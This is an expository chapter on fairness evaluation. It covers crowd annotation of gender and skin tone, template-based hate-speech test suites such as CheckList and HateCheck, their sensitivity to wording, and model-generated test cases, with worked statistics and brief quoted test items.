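The instructions differ most in how they deal with stereotypes. Under the MIAP guidelines, no single feature determined a person's gender expression, and the example pictures included women with short hair. Workers who were unsure between two age groups had to choose the older one. FACET's instructions gave several examples of each description and attribute, such as a ballerina and a breakdancer for "dancer".

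The shares of undecided cases depend partly on which people each dataset includes, so they are not a ranking of the workers. MIAP includes distant figures in crowds, which the COCO labels exclude by size and FACET mostly excludes by requiring a recognisable activity. FACET's workers found skin tone much harder to judge than gender, and "cannot be determined" appears in the skin tone labels for 37% of people.

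People whom workers cannot label are probably also hard for the model, so leaving them out likely makes the model look better than it is in use. If workers fail to label people in one group more often than in another, for instance because dim light hides darker skin, leaving them out also changes the measured gap between the groups. An evaluator can at least score the model on the people workers could not label as a separate slice.

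### Checks against gold-standard images

Zhao and colleagues admitted only workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an acceptance rate of 98%. They also prepared 57 images for which five people, including one author, had agreed on gender and on whether the skin was lighter or darker. Each batch of 50 images contained five of these, and workers could submit the batch only if they had labelled all five correctly.

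A check like this catches workers who click at random. It is much less informative about hard cases, because the researchers chose images on which everyone had already agreed.

FACET's workers had to pass a training test for each stage. Gustafson and colleagues labelled the test images themselves and accepted workers whose answers matched theirs closely enough. The researchers expected the test to screen out people with a consistent bias. It would also screen out people who consistently see an ambiguous face differently from the researchers, so some of the agreement among the remaining workers comes from this selection.

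Zhao and colleagues had three workers label each person in COCO images and used the answer that at least two of them gave. For gender, the workers failed to reach a consensus on 2.2% of people and were unsure about another 26.6%. They contradicted each other most often about children, people with hidden faces and people whose appearance goes against gender stereotypes. For skin colour on a six-point scale, they failed to reach a consensus on 15.4% of people. Merging the scale into "lighter" and "darker" reduced this only to 13.9%.

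Zhao and colleagues also used the new labels to test a cheaper method from earlier research, which inferred gender in COCO by looking for "man" or "woman" in the captions. This method labelled 5,413 images. The crowd workers agreed with 66.3% of these labels and contradicted only 1.4%. For the other 32.3%, no single gender fitted the image, often because the person was too small or because it showed both men and women. The captions also supplied a correct label for only 3,591 (33%) of the 10,780 images that the workers could label. People had written the captions to describe the scene, and they could describe a surfer, for example, without mentioning gender.

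### How far observers agree on skin tone

Candice Schumann, who led the MIAP work, also led *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), a study designed to measure agreement directly. It used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades from light to dark. The researchers took 1,515 images of 19 people in different poses and lighting. They photographed each person within four hours so that a tan could not change the correct label. Ellis Monk, the scale's creator and a co-author, approved the reference label for each person.

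Five trained crowd workers in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) labelled every image. The researchers measured agreement within each country with the intraclass correlation, which compares two sources of variation:

intraclass correlation = variation between people pictured ÷ (variation between people pictured + variation between workers' answers about the same person)

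A value of 1 means workers always give the same answer about a person. Across all images of each person, the values ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 in the five countries, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for well-lit images and 0.82 to 0.95 for difficult ones.

These values are high, but they depend on who is in the pictures. Suppose workers' answers about the same person typically vary by one point, a variance of 1. If the people pictured are spread evenly over all ten shades, the variance between them is 8.25 and the correlation is 8.25 ÷ 9.25, or 0.89. If they are spread evenly over only shades 2, 3 and 4, the variance between them is 0.67 and the correlation drops to 0.40, although the workers agree just as closely on each person. The 19 people covered the full scale, which favours a high correlation.

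In a second test by Schumann and colleagues, workers labelled 86,809 faces in ordinary photographs from Open Images, where lighter skin is much more common. The correlation was still between 0.875 and 0.91.

Workers also came close to Monk's own labels. The median answer of all 25 workers was within one point of his for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance was 0.78 points. This is evidence that workers can learn to use the scale as its creator intended, although it compares them with one expert's judgement rather than a physical measurement of skin.

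### Annotators' backgrounds

Workers within each country can agree with one another while labeling differently from workers in other countries. If every worker in one country labels three people 3, 5 and 7, and every worker in another labels the same people 4, 6 and 8, agreement within each country is perfect, but the second country's labels are all one point higher. Schumann and colleagues found statistically significant differences of this kind between regions, for the 19 people and for the faces in Open Images.

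In their smaller study, five professional photographers in India and five in the United States labelled pictures of the same people. The two groups' answers differed significantly for only three images, but the gap on these could be large, with the Indian photographers tending to choose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans shades 5 to 7. With so few photographers, three significant results from several dozen tests could partly be due to chance, so the crowd study is better evidence that labels differ by region.

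A worker's profession can also affect their labels. In a pilot, Schumann and colleagues found that dermatologists were more likely to estimate the skin tone beneath a person's clothes, as they might for a patient, while photographers judged the skin tone visible in the picture after allowing for the lighting.

Zhao and colleagues found no effect of the workers' own race. Two workers of the same race differed by 0.870 points on average when they judged a person's skin colour, and two workers of different races by 0.857. For gender, the average differences were 0.109 between workers of the same gender and 0.112 between a man and a woman.

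The two results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues compared racial groups on a single crowdsourcing platform, where 77% of the workers were white and all had passed the same gold-standard check, while Schumann and colleagues compared countries. A small difference between groups would also be hard to see in Zhao and colleagues' averages, because any two workers differ by almost a point.

A rater's background can affect task labels too. Schumann and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ judged the toxicity of online comments differently from other raters. They also cite a study in which raters from two regions differed on whether a chatbot's replies were safe. For a toxicity slice, the choice of raters may therefore matter more when labeling whether a comment is toxic than when labeling whether it mentions Muslims.

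For skin tone, Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two workers from each of five regions, or ten per image, when the picture is difficult. For good pictures, one per region should be enough. They based this on the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k workers from the reliability r of one:

reliability of k workers = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one worker has a reliability of 0.6, the formula gives 0.82 for three workers, 0.88 for five and 0.94 for ten, so most of the gain comes from the first few workers added. Adding workers does not remove a bias that they all share, so two workers from each of five countries would be better than ten from one country.

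### From skin-tone labels to slices

A one-point disagreement matters only once the evaluator divides the scale into slices. If the "darker" slice starts at shade 6, a rating of 5 or 6 determines which slice a person is in, and hiring workers in a different country could move many people from one slice to the other.

Gustafson and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing all three workers' answers instead of a single value and by requiring each worker to choose at least two neighbouring shades. In one analysis they also compare people at shades 1 to 3 with people at shades 8 to 10, so a one-point disagreement can still move someone into or out of a slice, but not from one slice to the other. However, most of FACET's labels fall between shades 3 and 6, so this comparison leaves out much of the data.

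When evaluators treat each shade in FACET as its own slice, the slices overlap. The shares of people who received each shade add up to 272%, so the average person appears in nearly three slices. An object detector drew a closely fitting box around 85.0% of people at shade 1 and 80.4% at shade 10. Neighbouring slices share so many people that the rates for the shades in between are almost bound to change smoothly, so evaluators can learn little from them about where performance starts to fall.

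Combining attributes quickly makes slices small. Among people with dreadlocks, the detector scored 94.8% for those with lighter skin and 85.7% for those with darker skin. But only 296 people in FACET have dreadlocks, and each slice contains only some of them. Similarly, only 226 of Zhao and colleagues' 15,762 labelled COCO images show women with darker skin.

### Why agreement does not establish identity

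Workers who look at the same photograph share the same evidence, so they can agree and still be wrong. For example, three workers may all label a woman as a man because she has short hair and wears a suit.

A majority vote removes only mistakes that workers make independently. If each of three workers has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If all three make the same errors, for example because a person's haircut misleads them, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and adding more workers who make those errors would not lower that rate.

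Some identities have no reliable visible sign. The MIAP labels have no "non-binary" option because, as Schumann and colleagues explain, nobody can label gender identity from an image. FACET does let workers record that someone appears to be outside the gender binary, and they did so for 95 of 49,551 people. Those 95 are people whose appearance workers found hard to place, so the figure is not a sound estimate of how many non-binary people are in the photographs.

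Whether this matters depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. Observers' answers are the right labels for testing whether a detector misses people who look dark-skinned, and high agreement between observers is good evidence that the slice is accurate. But to test whether a product works equally well for the women and men who use it, the slice should contain people who identify as women or men, and agreement between observers cannot establish how people identify.

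The difference can change the measured performance, because observers and models may misjudge the same people. Suppose 95% of the women in a dataset look the way observers expect women to look, and a gender classifier is right about 98% of them but only half of the other 5%. Its accuracy for women is 95.6%. If observers label that 5% as men, the measured accuracy for women rises to 98%, and the classifier's correct answers about the mislabeled women count as mistakes in the slice of men.

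### Labels that people give themselves

The direct way to learn someone's gender or age is to ask. Casual Conversations, a collection of videos for testing computer vision, uses the age and gender that participants reported. Its second version has about 26,000 videos of 5,600 people. In both versions, outside observers labeled skin tone, because people find it hard to place their own skin on a scale and because the shade that others perceive is the relevant one for many tests.

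Self-reports give the evaluator much better knowledge of who belongs in the slice, but recruiting participants is expensive and, as Schumann and colleagues point out, the resulting pictures tend to be cleaner than ordinary photographs. This makes the slice less realistic than one taken from COCO or Open Images, and a model that recognises people who sit facing a camera may still fail on a cyclist in the rain.

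Recruiting the people in the pictures makes consent simpler. The 19 people in the skin-tone study agreed to the release of their pictures for research, testing models and training annotators, and the terms forbid training models on the pictures. A worker who labels a stranger in a street photograph guesses that person's gender or skin tone without asking them.

Repeated pictures of the same person also make these collections smaller than they look. A group that makes up 1% of the participants in the second version of Casual Conversations would have 56 people and, at the average rate, about 260 videos. If a model fails on one video of a person, it is more likely to fail on the next. When the correlation between a person's videos is ρ and each person has m of them, n videos carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

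n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 4.6 videos per person and a correlation of 0.5 between videos of the same person, the 260 videos provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. The reduction is greater for the skin-tone study, whose 1,515 images show only 19 people. Those images are well suited to training annotators, but a model's average score on them would depend mostly on how it handles a few faces.

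An evaluator can combine both kinds of label by having crowd workers describe a few hundred people who have also reported their own gender. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the slice precision and recall of the workers' labels for gender identity, which can help to correct results on a larger set that has only observers' labels. These figures will probably be too high, because a face in a posed video is easier to judge than one in a crowd.

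## Test suites written by hand and filled from templates

A template is a sentence with a blank, such as "My [GROUP] neighbour is kind". The writer chooses the slice by filling the blank, for example with "Muslim", so slice precision is close to 100%. The writer also knows the task label, because the sentence is harmless whichever group it names. Slice recall means little here because there is no larger dataset with examples the suite could miss.

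Filling the blanks in one template with seven groups, ten nouns and twenty adjectives quickly produces 7 × 10 × 20 = 1,400 sentences. They provide much less information about a model than 1,400 comments by different people, because a model that handles their shared sentence structure incorrectly will probably fail on most of them.

### CheckList and its three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this practice into a method called CheckList. Like software engineers, who often test a program only by its inputs and outputs, the evaluator does not need to look inside the model. The evaluator lists the capabilities a task requires, such as handling negation or treating groups alike, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The examples below come from tests of Google's commercial sentiment service in late 2019.

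- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers. One template combined a negation, a positive verb and a noun, as in "I didn't love the food." The service got 76.4% of these sentences wrong.
- An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced one place name with another in tweets to airlines, the service's prediction changed for 20.8% of the tweets.
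- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way or leave it where it is. Adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but the service's score rose by more than 0.1 for 34.6% of the tweets.

Invariance and directional tests need no task labels, because the evaluator only compares two predictions. They can also start from real text. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" in collected comments gives two slices with natural wording, though some of the new comments will make no sense, such as one that mentions a Muslim Easter service.

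CheckList's software also helps users fill in the blanks. Given "I really ... the flight", a language model suggests words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", and the user sorts them into positive and negative lists.

To find out whether the method helps, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in natural language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without guidance, six received a list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template tools. The table gives averages per person.

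| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and template tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or more out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Adding templates made each test about forty times larger but raised the number of serious bugs found only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference too small to trust with six people in each group. The participants rated the bugs themselves, but a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly the same totals.

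The method also helped the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already tested its model thoroughly. In a five-hour session, the team devised about 30 tests and had time to run roughly 20. These exposed many faults the team had not known about, even in areas it already had its own benchmarks for, such as negation.

### How HateCheck's authors built and checked it

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote abuse to criticise it, so the suite includes such posts.

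The reviews and interviews produced 59 candidate functions, each a type of text that a model should classify correctly. Röttger and colleagues kept 29, dropping those without a clear right answer, such as hateful jokes, and those that need more context than a single English text. Eighteen of the 29 cover ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover non-hateful text that resembles hateful text. "I love immigrants", for instance, contrasts with "I hate immigrants".

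They then wrote 460 templates, which produced 3,495 test cases, and wrote another 406 cases individually. The 3,901 cases average about nine words and cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

Ten trained annotators checked the task labels, with five reading each case. Röttger and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

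kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, averaged over all cases. Five annotators form ten pairs, so a case with a four-to-one vote has an agreement of 6 in 10. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the overall proportions. With about 68% of cases hateful, chance agreement is 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%.

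The suite's kappa was 0.93, which corresponds to about 97% observed agreement. The figure is high partly because Röttger and colleagues left out disputed kinds of text and trained the annotators on the researchers' definition of hate.

For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators confirmed the intended label. Deleting only those would have left some groups with fewer cases than others, so Röttger and colleagues deleted all 173 cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

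Even a label that annotators agree on depends on the definition used. In September 2026, Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases that all four of their language models got wrong, about ten times as many as they would expect if the models erred independently. Twenty-four of these were abuse of individuals or of targets that are not protected groups, such as "You are human garbage," which Röttger and colleagues therefore count as non-hateful. An evaluator with a broader definition of hate would count the models' answers to these 24 cases as correct.

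Templates are harder to fill for languages with more inflection. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, had native speakers write 36,582 cases in ten languages. A German template needs separate blanks for gender, number and case, because "the Jew" is "der Jude" as a subject and "den Juden" as an object. Annotators also disagreed more often than in the English suite. The language experts blamed most of the disagreement on annotators who had not followed the guidelines, so they kept every case and published the votes. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the design to Southeast Asian languages, and some successors of HateCheck use language models to write the cases.

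### Comparing groups on matched sentences

In the final suite, 421 templates have a version for each of the seven groups. Röttger and colleagues used them to compare four classifiers in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT, a small language model, trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The other two were the commercial services Perspective and SiftNinja.

| Accuracy on 421 sentences about | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
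|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The scores are out of date, since the language models that Wang and Song tested get more than 95% of the suite right, but they show what a matched comparison can establish. The first BERT model was about 70% accurate on six groups and 34.9% accurate on women. With real comments, such a gap could arise because comments about women are longer or more sarcastic than comments about Muslims. In this suite, every sentence about women has a counterpart about Muslims with the same wording and task label, so the difference must come from how the model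 handles the group's name.

A classifier can score equally across groups and still perform poorly. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 22.8% on every group. SiftNinja's scores are barely higher, and they are similar across groups mainly because it missed nearly all the hate.

Matching also makes small gaps easier to detect. Suppose a classifier is right on 340 of the 421 sentences about Muslims and on 325 of those about women, a gap of 3.6 points. With two unrelated sets of 421 comments, the 95% interval around that gap would be about ±5.5 points, so it could easily be chance. With matched sentences, only the templates on which the two versions get different results add uncertainty. If the classifier is right only about Muslims on b = 18 templates and only about women on c = 3, the interval is:

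±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = ±1.96 × √(21 − 225 ÷ 421) ÷ 421 ≈ ±2.1 points

These advantages hold only for templates that exist for every group. HateCheck also contains 81 cases with slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and only some groups have such slurs. One of Wang and Song's models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On matched templates, its false-alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other groups.

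Swapping the group name in a template can also change whether the sentence sounds like hate. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, but "that trans person" mentions a detail that a speaker would usually leave out. A threat against "that woman" may therefore sound like a private quarrel, while the same threat against "that trans person" may sound like hate. The explanations that Wang and Song collected fit this reading. The model Hy4 Preview missed hate against women in 30 templates. For 22 of them, its explanation was that the sentence expressed personal dislike or did not target a group, yet its explanation for another group's version of the same sentence referred to protected status.

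Wang and Song make a good argument that this is a fault in the model. HateCheck's annotators worked from one definition and confirmed the hateful label for both versions. Adding that definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced the model's excess misses for women only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, and the change was not statistically significant. The gap is an error for a model that applies the suite's definition, even if a natural reading of the words helps explain it.

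Matching makes the test sentences less realistic, because a sentence that fits all seven groups cannot be typical of any one of them. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the suite lacks group-specific hate, such as misogynistic tropes. The suite also names its groups directly, so a classifier's score on Muslims does not measure how it handles comments that refer to them through mosques or headscarves.

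### Why suite accuracy does not predict accuracy in use

Hateful cases make up 68.8% of HateCheck. Perspective was right on 89.5% of them and on 48.2% of the non-hateful cases, so its overall accuracy was:

0.688 × 89.5% + 0.312 × 48.2% = 76.6%

Real discussions contain far less hate. In the Civil Comments data, 8% of comments are toxic, and toxicity is a broader category. If 8% of comments were hateful and Perspective kept the same two accuracies, its overall accuracy would be:

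0.08 × 89.5% + 0.92 × 48.2% = 51.5%

The share of flagged comments that really are hateful would fall even further, from 79% to 13%.

But 51.5% is no better a forecast than 76.6%, because reweighting corrects the balance between hateful and non-hateful text without changing the content of either. Röttger and colleagues wrote the non-hateful cases to resemble hate, while most harmless comments on a news site are about things like football or taxes and don't resemble it. The suite contains no information about what share of harmless comments are like its difficult cases. If only 5% were, and Perspective were right on 99% of the rest, its accuracy would be 96.5% on harmless comments and 96% overall.

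The same problem arises within each half. Perspective was right on 98% of non-hateful cases with swearing but only 3.8% of those that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die." Its 48.2% accuracy on non-hateful cases is an average over 11 functions, and the writers chose how many cases to include in each function without matching how often people write such things.

Röttger and colleagues asked annotators to flag unrealistic cases. Twenty-three cases were flagged by one annotator, and none by more than one. This is good evidence that someone could have written each sentence, but it does not make the collection representative.

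### The same classifiers on templates and on real comments

Borkan and colleagues directly compared their template test suite with the Civil Comments data by running two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier on both. The suite has 77,000 sentences, which use 50 identity terms. The two versions were the original classifier and a later one whose developers had tried to reduce its bias against identity words.

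One of their measures, BPSN AUC, captures the risk of false alarms. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment about the group receives a lower toxicity score than a randomly chosen toxic comment from the rest of the data. Suppose three harmless comments about a group score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and two toxic comments from elsewhere score 0.7 and 0.8. The harmless comment scores lower in four of the six possible pairs, which gives 0.67. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

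On the template sentences, the two versions scored as follows for some of the terms:

| Identity term | Original version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 |

More than half the time, the original version rated a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about someone else.

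The lower scores and larger differences between groups on real comments must come from the content of the comments or from errors in their labels. Real comments are harder to judge than short template sentences, and crowd workers sometimes mislabel them. The proportion of toxic comments cannot explain the results, because BPSN AUC compares pairs of comments and does not depend on how many of each kind there are.

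The worst groups in the two sets broadly match, most clearly for gay people, who were near the bottom on both. But comments about Black and Jewish people were also among those the classifiers most often rated as too toxic. On templates, "black" had an almost perfect BPSN AUC, and no religious term was among the 20 lowest-scoring terms. An evaluator using only the templates and BPSN AUC would have found the problem with "gay" but missed the one with "black".

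The template sentences, which are short, also made the later version's improvement look more general than it was. On real comments shorter than 100 characters, the later version did better than the original for most groups, but across comments of all lengths the two hardly differed. Its developers had added harmless training examples with identity words, most of them short, so the remedy may not have carried over to longer text. Longer comments also had less bias to remove.

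Templates can also make a model look worse than real text does. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT sentiment model that was 91.5% accurate on sentences containing negation from its own film-review data. It failed on 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The change of subject from films to flights may explain some of the failures, but the template also isolates a difficult construction that makes up only a small part of ordinary negation. So an evaluator cannot correct template scores by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

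### How much the wording matters

A suite's author usually writes one version of each template. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much the wording matters. They reworded templates from earlier bias studies by hand, keeping the content similar. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTION] due to the situation". A small group of specialists voted on which rewordings to keep. The researchers then used the old and new templates to measure the bias of models built on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT.

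Across four tasks, the average bias on the new templates differed from the original value by between −81% and +162%. The 81% fall came from a task in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and the difference between male and female words also changed direction. The 162% rise came from a test of which personality traits a model associates with men. With "[PERSON] is [TRAIT]", the model associated 21% of negative traits more strongly with men than with women. That share was 71% when "was" replaced "is", and 3% when "can be described as" did.

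Those two extremes each rest on a single original template with three or four rewordings. The toxicity results are more solid because they use five originals and 43 rewordings. Seshadri and colleagues summed the absolute differences between each identity term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate, then did the same for missed toxic sentences. With the original templates, the total was 7.69 for false alarms and 1.22 for misses, so an evaluator using only those templates would have worried almost entirely about false alarms. Rewording the templates cut the total for false alarms by 25%, to 5.78, and raised the total for misses by 127%, to 2.77.

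Rewording a template changed the measured values more often than the conclusion about gender bias. For 27 of 40 reworded sentiment templates, a statistical test for gender bias had the same result as for the original template. Of the other 13, nine removed a significant difference, three introduced a significant difference, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though the effect looks smaller once random variation is removed. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight language models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, phrasing the question in five equivalent ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype.

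Some of those changes would have happened without rewording, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. In a fairer comparison on part of the data, 10.5% of the answers changed across three different wordings and 6.3% changed across three repeats of the same wording. The effect of wording is therefore about four percentage points, but it varied so much between models that this estimate may not hold for others.

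Small changes in individual answers can still noticeably change a model's overall result. Depending on the wording, the share of stereotypes that a model agreed with varied by 10 percentage points for GPT-5.4, by 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by up to 14 across the eight models. The ranking of the models changed little under four of the five wordings.

Using more templates reduces error in estimating a model's average score across a test suite. Gan and colleagues compared ways of spending 200 responses per model, taking the average over 360 templates as the correct value. The templates varied in task, assigned role, tone and wording. The average error was 10.63 points when all 200 responses came from one template and 1.86 when they were drawn at random from the whole set. Because error was measured against the suite's own average, these results don't show whether 360 templates represent real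 use better than one does.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Locating* that rewording a prompt can leave a bias in place while changing other behaviour. They asked two commercial models to rate the intelligence of people living at 500 places around the world, using the original prompt and four variants. Given only map coordinates, both models gave lower ratings under every variant to places with higher infant mortality. But when the researchers reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna's refusals rose from 10% to 61%. Its bias score then described only the 39% of places it rated, which may differ from the rest.

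Natural paraphrases can also reduce an effect without removing it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail? (2026)* measures how far apart sentences about different groups lie in a model's internal representations. When a language model paraphrased the templates, the separation fell to roughly half or less. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8, but the groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable. A strict filter kept only 208 pairs, so the paraphrases were not a random sample of natural language.

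### Finding faults and estimating rates

Defenders of these suites usually argue that they are meant to reveal faults, and that other data should be used to estimate how often those faults occur. Röttger and colleagues present HateCheck as a complement to tests on real hate speech and warn against making broad claims from good results. They write that passing a test reveals only "the absence of a particular weakness".

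The defence is sound within limits, because failures and successes support different conclusions. If Perspective flags "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful, the fault exists, however rarely people write such sentences. If it passes, the evaluator has learned little beyond how it handles that construction. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this with the template "I am a [GROUP] [NOUN]". Their BERT model always rated the sentence as negative when the group was "black", "gay", "lesbian" or "atheist", which is clear evidence of bias. Three commercial services always rated it as neutral, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that those services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

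The defence does not apply to an evaluator who uses the percentages to choose between two products or to claim that bias has fallen by half. The percentages depend on which sentences the writers included and how they worded them. To support either conclusion, the evaluator has to test for the fault in real data. For example, HateCheck found that Perspective was right on fewer than one in five posts that quote or criticise hate speech. That is a reason to collect several hundred real posts of this kind, check how common they are on the site in question, and measure the false-alarm rate on them.

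## Test cases produced by generative models

A generative model can write sentences that no template would produce, or add a thousand synthetic patient records to a group that has thirty. The evaluator still chooses the group first, in a prompt or a table column, but the model generates everything else. A generated test case may therefore fall outside the requested group, carry the wrong task label or test something the evaluator did not ask about.

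### AdaTest: a model proposes and a person filters

AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg presented in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), relies on a person to catch such mistakes. The evaluator picks a topic, such as harmless comments about Muslims, and writes a few test cases. A language model receives them as examples and writes more. The software runs the model under test on the new cases and lists the likely failures first. The evaluator reads the top of the list and discards any cases that are off topic or have no clear right answer. The remaining cases become examples for the next round, which steers the language model towards more failures.

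Because a person approves each case, slice precision should be about as high as with a careful annotator. But like slice discovery, the loop searches for failures, so the failure rate in the finished suite does not estimate the rate in use. If the evaluator built the suite against only one classifier, it is also a poor basis for comparing that classifier with another, since every round favoured sentences that the first one gets wrong.

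### GPT-HateCheck: a second model as the filter

In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) replaced the person with a second model. They asked GPT-3.5 to write messages for 24 of HateCheck's 29 functions, leaving out the five about unusual spellings. For functions that concern a group, they requested 40 messages about each of the same seven groups.

The second model estimates whether one text implies another, a task called natural language inference. For each function, Jin and colleagues wrote statements that a valid message should imply. For example, a message that negates a hateful statement first had to imply "That text contains a negation." The software then deleted the negation words and tested whether the remaining text implied hate speech against the group. The message was kept only if it passed both tests.

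The filter kept 4,731 of 5,874 messages, or 81%. It rejected the most messages for functions that depend on a fine distinction. When asked to negate a hateful statement about women, GPT-3.5 wrote "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered." That message mentions women and is harmless, so its slice membership and task label are correct, but a classifier can label it correctly without handling negation.

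The share that passed also differed between groups, from 74% for women to 91% for Black people. This may be because Jin and colleagues refined their prompts on messages about Black people and then reused them for the other groups. The groups end up with different sentences and a different mix of functions, so the suite does not allow the matched comparison that templates do.

Crowd workers then judged the task label and the function of 951 of the unfiltered messages, which were either about trans people or about no protected group. A doctoral student judged the function again.

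| Messages that match the request | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task label, crowd workers | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Function, crowd workers | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Function, one expert | 83.3% | 88.6% |

The filter discarded about a fifth of these messages for a small gain. The figures imply that about 87% of the discarded messages had the right task label, and the expert judged that 64% of them matched their function. The filter also let some bad messages through. One of these, generated as an example of abuse aimed at a group without protected status, calls for all heterosexuals to be "eradicated from society". Its intended label is "not hateful", which is wrong because HateCheck's definition of hate covers sexual orientation.

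The figures for function are uncertain because the crowd workers agreed barely more often than chance (kappa of 0.05), and the alternative is one person's opinion.

The generated messages are more varied than HateCheck's. Jin and colleagues measured repetition with self-BLEU, which compares the word sequences in each case with those in the rest of the suite. For sequences of up to four words, the generated messages scored 0.59 and HateCheck scored 0.76. The messages also contain group-specific hate that HateCheck lacks, such as the claim that trans people are mentally ill.

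The evidence that the messages are more natural is weaker. It is a drop from 67 to 22 in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. But text written by one language model tends to be easy for another to predict, and real posts full of slang and typing errors might well have a higher perplexity than either suite.

The generated messages exposed faults that the templates had missed. HateBERT, a small model trained to detect abuse, was less accurate on the generated messages for 10 of 13 hateful functions, often because the hate contained no slurs or swearing. For 7 of 11 non-hateful functions, it was less accurate on the templates. On three functions its accuracy differed between the two suites by as much as 30 percentage points, so even the score for a single function depends heavily on who or what wrote the sentences.

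### SEAHateCheck: generated cases beside templates

*SEAHateCheck* contains both template-based and model-written test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked 16,415 cases made from translated templates, and 13,579 of them (83%) met the quality criteria. The researchers gave these as examples to SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, which wrote another 19,802 cases. They chose SEA-LION over another model because it refused fewer requests for hateful text. Its remaining refusals may leave some kinds of abuse under-represented.

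The generated cases are about 50% longer than the templates and use more slang. But native speakers checked only 400 of them, 100 per language, with three people reading each. A case passed if all three chose the intended task label, none objected to its wording or to missing context, and it matched the requested group and function. On average, 72% passed. The other rows of the table give the average share of positive votes on each question.

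| Generated cases | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met all criteria | 72% | 61% | 75% | 80% |
| Intended task label | 83% | 80% | 85% | 91% |
| Requested group | 87% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Requested function | 47% | 61% | 70% | 65% |
| Natural wording | 71% | 82% | 89% | 99% |

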